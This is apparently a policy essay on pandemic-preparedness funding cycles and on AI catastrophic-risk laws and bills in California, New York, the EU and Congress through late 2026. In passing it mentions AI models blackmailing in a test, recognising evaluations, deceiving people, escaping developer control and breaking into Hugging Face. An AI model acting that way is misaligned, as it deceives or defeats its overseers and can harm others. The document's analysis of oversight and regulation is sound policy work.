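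Some legal powers do expire on their end date, and Congress has kept them in force with short extensions. Seven of them now expire on December 31, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* (2026). One allows the health department to hire temporary disaster medical staff directly. Another exempts companies from antitrust law when they meet with the government to coordinate work on vaccines and treatments.

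Renewal of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) has had support from both parties. A Senate committee approved a renewal bill 17 to 3 in July 2023 (American Hospital Association, *Senate committee advances bill to reauthorize preparedness programs*, 2023). But House Republicans wanted a narrower bill that left out drug shortages. In December 2024, party leaders put a compromise into a year-end spending package. They removed it, along with much else, after President-elect Trump's transition team objected to the package's size (Murphy, *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, 2026).

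On November 24, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced a new renewal bill. Dunn had earlier asked Anthropic's Jack Clark about the blackmail test. In Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), both sponsors justified the bill with recent news: Trahan mentioned measles and flu, and Dunn mentioned Ebola, a suspected plague incident in Russia and Iran's nuclear ambitions.

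The bill will expire unless Congress passes it before January 3, when a new Congress begins. As of December 3, Senate leaders were negotiating another year-end package that would combine government funding with the defense and farm bills, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. The House passed the previous renewal in late 2018 but had to start again in January 2019 for the same reason, as the hospital association reported in *House passes legislation to reauthorize preparedness programs* (2019).

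Even a full renewal would not guarantee funding. In July 2026, federal health agencies estimated that they would need $53.3 billion for 2027 to 2029, but flat funding would provide about $20 billion, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*.

### Panic and neglect

Public health experts call this pattern a cycle of panic and neglect. An outbreak frightens the public, Congress passes an emergency bill, and agencies hire staff and sign contracts. When the outbreak ends, the money runs out and other issues take over. Agencies then lose staff, and companies lose interest in products that only the government would buy, so in the next emergency Congress has to pay to rebuild what the last bill created. Julie Gerberding, a former CDC director, called this "boom and bust" funding at a panel that Murphy summarised.

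| Request | Amount requested | What Congress provided | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, March 1976 | $135 million | $135 million | 3 weeks |
| Bird flu, November 2005 | $7.1 billion | $6.1 billion | 7 months, in two bills |
| Ebola, November 2014 | $6.2 billion | $5.4 billion | 6 weeks |
| Zika, February 2016 | $1.9 billion | $1.1 billion | 7 months |
| Future biological threats, March 2022 | $88 billion over five years | Nothing close to the request | – |

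The last request was much larger than the others, so its failure does not prove that Congress pays only for current threats. But small preparedness programs have also had trouble getting funded. Work on emerging diseases has no dedicated funding, although BARDA and its partners estimate that they need $775 million for it. *Twenty years of PAHPA modernization through reauthorization* (Reiling, 2026) reports that most of the money for such work has come from emergency bills after Ebola, Zika and COVID-19. Reiling works for a coalition that lobbies for more of this research.

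Voters may be part of the reason governments spend little on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief. It gained no detectable votes from preparedness spending, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 prevented about $15 of future damage. Over roughly the same period, the government spent around $3 billion a year on relief and less than $200 million a year on preparedness.

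The study was observational, and counties that receive a lot of relief differ from others in many ways. Preparedness spending was also so small that the study could have missed a modest effect on votes. Still, the explanation makes sense. Families know who sent them a relief check, but they may never learn that a new drainage channel kept their house from flooding. A politician who funds preparedness also has to spend the money now, when the benefit may come under someone else.

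The pandemic record suggests that experts can be believed and still not get lasting funding. Mathews feared having to explain a pandemic that he could have stopped, but that fear is strong only while the threat seems close. The warnings that led to laws or money fastest followed a recent outbreak, came when an agency was ready to act, and included a request for a specific sum. Coats's 2019 warning was accurate but included no request that a committee could vote on. These are only a few cases, though, and the outbreaks themselves also created public demand for action.

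### Where the comparison with AI fails

Officials who hear a pandemic warning can draw on past pandemics. Cooper's father, a doctor, had told him about the deaths of 1918, and Mathews gave Ford a new book about that pandemic. A witness who warns that AI could cause extinction has no earlier case to cite. AI incidents may partly fill this gap, but a model that misbehaves in a test is much further from extinction than a flu outbreak is from a pandemic.

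Preparedness laws also mostly pay companies, whereas most proposals to prevent an AI catastrophe would restrict them. Drug makers have reason to lobby for BARDA's budget, and no industry profits from viruses spreading. Rules on laboratories that do dangerous research are the closer comparison in biology. The Senate's 2023 bill covered laboratory safety, but it never became law.

Emergency laws passed in a panic can still help during a pandemic. Congress passed its main COVID-19 laws after the virus had arrived, and the money still helped to produce vaccines that saved many lives. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, an emergency bill might come too late to do anything. The cycle of panic and neglect, which is wasteful for pandemics, could therefore be disastrous for a permanent loss of control, though it might work tolerably well for smaller AI accidents.

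A false alarm about AI could also be harder to recognize than the one about swine flu. By early 1977, anyone could see that the swine flu epidemic had not come. An extinction warning without a date can't clearly be proved wrong, which protects the speaker from a public embarrassment like Sencer's but also lets critics dismiss the claim as untestable. A researcher who tells a committee that disaster will probably come within three years takes a risk much like the one the flu experts took, and could limit it by stating the odds and what evidence would change them.

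## Bills traced from warning to statute: California, New York, Brussels and Washington

The 2022 federal act on global catastrophic risks ordered a study and required nothing of AI companies. California's legislature has twice tried to go further. Its first bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest AI models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, with large penalties if they failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a much weaker successor, SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced both bills. Committee staff recorded many of the changes along the way, so readers can see which parts of a catastrophic risk claim survived.

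### SB 1047

In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means proposing it, helping to draft it and arguing for it. One of SB 1047's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had published the 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". People who made extinction claims could therefore shape the bill without testifying. Scoring testimony against a bill's text, as Bosley and colleagues did, would miss this influence.

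Warnings of extinction also appeared in the legislature's own documents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing that June, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that losing control of AI could result in human extinction. The analysis then calls the bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger. The state Senate had already passed the bill 32 to 1 when the letter came out, so the letter can't have inspired it, but staff used the letter to explain to members why the bill mattered.

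The bill's legal definitions concerned smaller disasters. According to California's Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version covered weapons that caused mass casualties and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), called such events "critical harms". Its findings warned that AI "not properly subject to human controls" could help people create weapons of mass destruction, but did not mention extinction.

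The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations (basic arithmetic steps) and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed strong cybersecurity, a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and, from 2026, required them to have an independent audit every year.

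If a violation led to death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

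Wiener had already weakened part of the bill. In June it still required "reasonable assurance" that a developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. The final version required only "reasonable care", which is closer to ordinary negligence law, so a company that took sensible precautions might not be liable even if a disaster followed.

Bengio and Russell, who had testified in the US Senate in July 2023, supported the bill, as did Hinton. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued publicly that it would hurt academic research and smaller developers. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress were among the trade associations that opposed it. Committee staff replied that the requirements were "not onerous", since the companies said they already assessed these risks.

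### The veto

Newsom's veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in large part, agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting. But he wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions". He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

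Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. This understates the bill, which also required companies to be able to turn off the models they controlled and allowed the state to hold them liable for harm (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

Newsom probably vetoed SB 1047 more because of how much it required of the companies it covered than because it missed smaller models, his first objection. SB 53, which he later signed, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserved its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it left out more small developers than SB 1047 would have. If his main concern had been smaller models, he should have liked SB 53 less.

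### The governor's experts

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders to recommend an approach: Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047, but the experts who reviewed the group's draft included Bengio and Helen Toner, both of whom had given US senators serious warnings about AI.

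*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) noted that some AI harms, such as scams and bias, were well established. For others, including biological attacks and loss of control, the evidence was growing but incomplete, and experts disagreed about whether large-scale harm was months or decades away. The report did not try to decide how likely a catastrophe was. Because the evidence was incomplete, it favored rules that would produce more, such as requirements to publish test results and report accidents.

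This made the report useful to people who disagreed about the risk of extinction. Sceptics and worried researchers could both support incident reports, which might show whether the danger was small or large. The report also argued that government need not wait for harm to occur, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do extensive damage. It expressed uncertainty about whether the people who feared the most extreme risks were right, but said that if they were, the stakes of inaction would be "extremely high".

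In the final version of its report in June 2025, the group added that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since the March draft. It cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and findings that models could often tell when they were being tested.

The report's main historical argument came from the tobacco and oil industries, where companies had good internal research on the harm their products did but publicly stressed uncertainty. The group concluded that the state should make AI companies disclose what they knew and let outsiders check it, an approach it called "trust but verify".

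SB 53 cites this report in its findings, and the committee's analysis quotes it at length to justify many of the bill's provisions. These citations are much better evidence of influence than a resemblance between a speech and a bill. But Wiener needed Newsom's signature, and following a report Newsom had commissioned was an obvious way to get it, whether or not the report persuaded anyone. Newsom also chose the group's leaders, much as a committee chair chooses witnesses.

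### The two bills compared

The enacted text of SB 53, reprinted in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers the same subject as SB 1047 but is much weaker.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
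| Definition of catastrophe | Mass casualties (no number given) or, for some harms, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Write, publish and follow one |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down its models | No requirement |
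| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Developer must disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

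SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe what they do about catastrophic risk, without setting a level of safety that models must meet. A company would probably comply by publishing a weak plan and following it, but could face a penalty for breaking an ambitious one. That gives companies a reason to promise less, although journalists and rival companies could criticise a weak plan.

The penalty is also small, since a million dollars is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could owe it. Developers below the revenue threshold must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't.

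SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for deaths, which SB 1047 did not. An event that killed 51 people and one that killed everyone would fall into the same legal category. The low threshold has advantages even for someone worried about extinction, because companies have to assess dangers well short of it and the state can learn from smaller disasters. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 people, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so at least one late change made the bill stricter.

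The law also keeps a central part of the argument for extinction risk, that people could lose the ability to correct an AI system. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Large developers must explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. Deception in a test designed to provoke it is exempt, so they would not have to report the blackmail test that worried Representative Dunn.

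These provisions are binding, which suggests that the claims had some influence. A committee concerned only with fraud or deepfakes would have had no reason to write them.

The preamble also cites testimony, in a finding that the governor's report and "testimony from legislative hearings" reflect advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risks. Few statutes acknowledge testimony so openly. But findings are not binding, and this one cites testimony only as describing the problem, without linking it to any particular duty.

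### What industry removed

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* described SB 53 as an attempt to put the working group's recommendations into law. That is accurate for the disclosure recommendations, but the legislature dropped or reversed several others.

| Working group's advice | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Make companies publish their safety practices and test results | Follows the advice |
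| Have independent outsiders check companies' claims | Requires no audits (an earlier version did, from 2030) |
| Protect outside researchers who test models for dangers | Offers them no protection |
| Consider protecting people who report dangers even if no law has been broken | Protects employees who work on these risks, but not contractors |
| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from users | Follows the advice, but mostly for incidents that cause harm |
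| Avoid thresholds based on the size of the company | Uses a revenue threshold |
| Keep thresholds up to date | Has a state department advise the legislature once a year |

In September 2025 the committee's staff listed 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The changes removed the audits and the protection for contractors, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered. Researchers usually have to infer lobbying's influence from its results, so a legislature's own explanation for weakening a bill is unusually good evidence. The list does not show which company or group obtained each change, and it may include some routine corrections.

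The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group still objected to the million-dollar penalty, and asked for 60 days to correct violations before being fined. They also quoted the working group's warning about thresholds based on company size, and argued that the bill should cover small developers whose models were dangerous. But the analysis lists a higher revenue threshold among the concessions to the opposition, so the opponents may have disagreed among themselves. Large technology companies would have had an interest in the bill covering their smaller rivals.

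Anthropic supported SB 53 and praised it for using disclosure rules instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. The company said the bill would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did. The legislature made much the same finding about the major developers in the text of the law.

Even if SB 53 changes little about what companies do now, it makes voluntary safety practices harder to abandon. A large developer that stops publishing its safety plan, or misleads the public about following it, risks a lawsuit from the attorney general. Anthropic warned that without the law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes.

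It will be hard to tell how well SB 53 works. The law took effect in January 2026. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the first anonymised summary of them is not due until 2027.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It resembled SB 53 in requiring safety plans and incident reports, but gave companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same sums that SB 1047 would have allowed for a $100 million model. The bill was narrower in requiring that harm be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

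New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators promised to amend it the following year. The agreed changes brought it close to SB 53, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They kept the 72-hour deadline and created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

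In both states, legislators passed a bill with large penalties and a ban on releasing the most dangerous models, but the governor eventually signed something closer to a disclosure law. The two cases are not fully independent, because New York's negotiators could copy California's law.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further than either state's law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them later, and ChatGPT's release during the negotiations is at least as likely a reason as any warning about extinction.

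The act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it defines as the risk that the most capable models could have large effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. A model is included by default if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Bommasani and colleagues explain that the regulator can also consider other measures, such as how many businesses use a model, and that a scientific panel can warn it about models the threshold misses.

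Companies with such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. California's and New York's laws do not require companies to reduce risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. It names four systemic risks that they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Bengio chaired one of the groups of independent experts who drafted the code, which gave him a chance no US Senate witness has had to influence the wording of the rules.

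OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, but the act binds it anyway.

### Washington

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is the federal bill most clearly linked to the 2023 hearings. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who led the subcommittee that heard Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Russell, introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar companies from releasing advanced AI systems unless they take part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The programme would also help Congress judge whether AI could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence.

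This bill keeps both the extinction claim and a strong binding duty, but Congress has not passed it. The two senators may have drawn on what they heard in 2023, although two years of new models and test results came between then and the bill.

The strongest federal action so far came from the executive branch. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes these events and, as its title suggests, treats the result as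 licensing in practice.

The hearing probably had little to do with the administration's practice, even though Altman, Marcus and Graham had all supported licensing in May 2023. The administration used an existing national security power, so it needed no new law or testimony, and the next administration could drop the practice just as easily.

Federal law could also undo state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies had to keep complying unless Congress or a court intervened.

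### Why the strict duties disappeared

Even early versions of California's SB 1047 defined harm by mass casualties and dollar amounts, and a group worried about extinction was helping to promote the bill at the time. Industry pressure is therefore a poor explanation for the absence of the word "extinction" there, although these cases together could suggest that lobbyists remove such language and leave a harm threshold, disclosure and incident reports.

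Legal drafting is a better explanation for why extinction language drops out of bills. Courts and regulators need an event they can recognise and a company they can punish, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to do either. Extinction language seems to last longer where it doesn't have to be enforced. The 2022 act mentions extinction but only orders a study, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill mentions it as something for Congress to assess.

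Lobbying explains much of what happened to the duties. California's committee staff said so, and most of the provisions that disappeared would have cost companies money or exposed them to lawsuits. Disclosure survived partly because the largest developers already practised it.

The companies' consent was not always necessary. The EU's rules bind Meta even though it rejected the code of practice. The EU may have needed consent less because the leading AI companies matter much less to Europe's economy and tax revenue than to California's. The EU also avoided a numerical harm threshold, so the use of such thresholds may only reflect American drafting habits.

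Without evidence about Newsom's private reasoning, his ambitions do little to explain the Californian outcome, although some people attribute it to them. He is a likely candidate for president in 2028 and had reasons to please both technology donors and voters worried about AI. Vetoing a strict bill before signing a mild one might have achieved that, but ambition could just as easily explain the opposite decisions.

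Kayser-Bril (2026) offers a more radical explanation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, which argues that industry executives deliberately used the warnings to distract from existing harms. He points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised American companies' voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

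The sequence is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril acknowledges that he is guessing about the executives' motives. Some of the legislation also fits his argument badly. The final AI Act includes extra duties for the most powerful models in addition to its rules against discrimination. In California, a group known for its extinction warnings sponsored a bill that industry associations strongly opposed. The warnings came close to producing the strictest AI safety law in the country, which is the opposite of what a strategy to avoid regulation would aim for.

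His argument is more convincing about how SB 53 turned out. The law lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable, and Anthropic could support it without changing much of what it did. Companies may not have planned this when they began warning about extinction, but they benefited from a debate in which disclosure came to look like a reasonable compromise.

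## September 2026: extinction warnings from inside the labs and the response of Congress

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action, but Congress does not appear to have passed any law in response by early December. The episode is the closest yet to a real-world test of how a blunt extinction claim affects legislators, although several other events were also pushing them toward action.

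### The warnings

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity to speak publicly, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). His post, which accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views, Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Current employees then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come in the next few years. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined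 its board that week, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without better alignment methods.

Some people suspected the warnings were a marketing stunt, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon's loss of equity is evidence against that motive in his case, but Hubinger and Marks still worked for the company. By the following weekend, the heads of several leading companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were calling for slower development. Investors don't seem to have welcomed the alarm either. AI-related stocks fell worldwide on Monday, September 14, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

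### Attention without a vote

Most members who called for urgent action were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up" (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, 2026). Others were more cautious. Nathaniel Moran, who had asked about self-improving AI at the 2025 House hearing, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and called for prudent policymaking.

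The congressional leaders who controlled the schedule were much less alarmed. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the fears of extinction were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He argued that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. The House had four days in session left before the November election, and the only AI-related bill Johnson planned to bring to the floor concerned data centers. Several senators said Senate Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at a policy lunch on September 15.

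President Trump said on September 10 that he had no concerns about the danger, and four days later called it a "hoax". The next week he told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He accepted that the technology would be extremely powerful but not that it was dangerous, much as Representative Ritchie Torres had used the 2025 testimony to argue for racing.

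Senator Bernie Sanders planned a private, bipartisan, one-hour briefing for senators on September 16. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The AI companies had no speakers on the programme. As in April, Sanders could choose all the speakers himself, but this time one of them, Cotra, could describe an incident that had already happened.

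Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer requested a classified briefing for all senators on the administration's testing of powerful models, limits on technology transfers to China and preparations for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). These are established national security subjects, and senators can address them without taking a view on extinction.

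Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that Schumer made a serious mistake in 2023 when he moved much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. Because those sessions were private, voters and researchers cannot check what experts told senators or whether anyone disagreed.

### Bills before and after the post

*Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times, 2026) described dozens of lawmakers promoting new proposals to regulate AI models, but many of the best-known proposals were not new. Nobody seems to have published a count of AI safety bills before and after September 8. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) gives only a total of "dozens" by September 14, which includes bills meant to help the industry grow. The table covers six prominent proposals.

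| Proposal | Before September 8 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal: federal testing of advanced AI | Introduced in September 2025 | Sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote |
| Obernolte and Trahan: Frontier Act | Draft released in June 2026 | Sponsors promoted it |
| Lieu and Moran: mandatory "kill switch" | Introduced | Lieu promoted it |
| Thune and Klobuchar: Senate AI safety bill | Apparently under negotiation | Talks stalled by September 29 |
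| Sanders and Casar: ban on superintelligence | No bill | Unveiled on September 23 |
| House Democrat's bill to make it easier to sue AI developers | No public draft | Draft released on October 7 |

Four of the six bills predate Coxon's post, so the post's main effect on legislation may have been to give sponsors a better opportunity to promote bills they had already written. That still matters, because a bill that nobody discusses rarely gets a committee vote.

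The older proposals were also more modest than the warnings. The Frontier Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make large developers publish safety frameworks, including information on whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", a requirement similar to California's SB 53. But it would override state laws on AI development for three years, so it could suspend parts of the California and New York laws while creating a similar federal duty. One safety group had already said the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

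The kill switch bill would go further by requiring developers of powerful models to be able to shut them down, as SB 1047 would have done, and by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

### The superintelligence ban

On September 23, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a proposal that is the clearest example of an extinction claim in a binding provision. It would ban AI that exceeds human thinking across many domains or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

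Because a regulator can't wait to find out whether a system is capable of destroying humanity, the bill also bans "precursor characteristics", such as a system's ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify its own functions. These are easier to test for than superintelligence, but under a strict reading the ban might cover products that companies already sell, because some existing models have deceived people in tests.

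The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the two sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban, and called for "a more measured approach". Other critics objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement, the same objection that senators raised against the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek such agreements, but the pause would take effect whether or not any were reached.

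Coxon's post may have affected the timing of the proposal more than its contents. Sanders had held a public discussion of extinction risk in April, and he and Casar announced the ban within days of the post. A plan for a new federal department is hard to write in two weeks, so they had probably started earlier.

### The Senate talks

Republican majority leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating the bill with the best chance of passing in 2026. Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz was also involved. The bill built on an AI bill that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress.

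On September 10, two days after Coxon's post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the next week. By the following day there were disagreements over how far the bill should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

The negotiators were considering a "duty of care". The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could block unsafe models, but the draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The national debate had reopened a question that California had settled in the industry's favor when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained very similar provisions.

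OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks. Anthropic was sceptical, although its employees had been the first to raise the alarm. Democrats and safety groups were also sceptical, because they thought the bill risked letting the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard and wanted independent testing.

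By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any mark-up would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress in January (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The warnings had made agreement more urgent but had not settled how strict the bill should be or whether it should replace state laws. They may also have made a deal harder, since a Democrat who took the danger more seriously would have had more reason to reject a weak bill.

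Cantwell published her own framework on October 7, with six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). A House Democrat released the draft on lawsuits against AI developers the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

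### Proposals for a new committee

Several members wanted Congress to set up a committee on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, publicly called for a bipartisan Senate select committee. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, privately suggested a similar committee to his party's leaders in the House. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made the same call as Gallego on September 29 (Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

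A new committee is an easy proposal to support because members don't have to agree on what it should do. It would also make expert testimony much more common. But many select committees can investigate and hold hearings but cannot approve bills, so a new panel could increase attention to AI while leaving the later steps of policy uptake to existing committees. Some members also worried that it would overlap with those committees. One senior House Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually make speakers less credible, but still liked the idea because it would save staff time.

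According to the Office of Senator Gallego, the committee would cover national security, jobs, children, consumers, privacy, civil rights, elections, critical infrastructure and energy, as well as how to stay ahead in AI development. With so many tasks, it might spend very little time on extinction. Senators had responded to Sam Altman's fears in May 2023 by raising a similarly broad range of issues.

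### After the election

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which changed who would write the next bill. Many Democrats had from the start treated AI as a task for 2027. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender in September that AI should be one of the top priorities in the next Congress.

The subject then became part of a contest for Senate leadership. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, to ask for their plans on "affordability, accountability, and AI safety" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). On AI, he discussed entry-level jobs, electricity bills and water first, and then catastrophic incidents. He did not mention extinction, but he asked the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or their successors, to stop AI from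 advancing "beyond our ability to control".

Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a joint congressional committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He cited recent cyber disruptions as evidence of the danger. By then, attention had lasted more than ten weeks after Coxon's post, longer than a simple panic might have, but new hacking incidents had helped sustain it.

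That month, Amodei also proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

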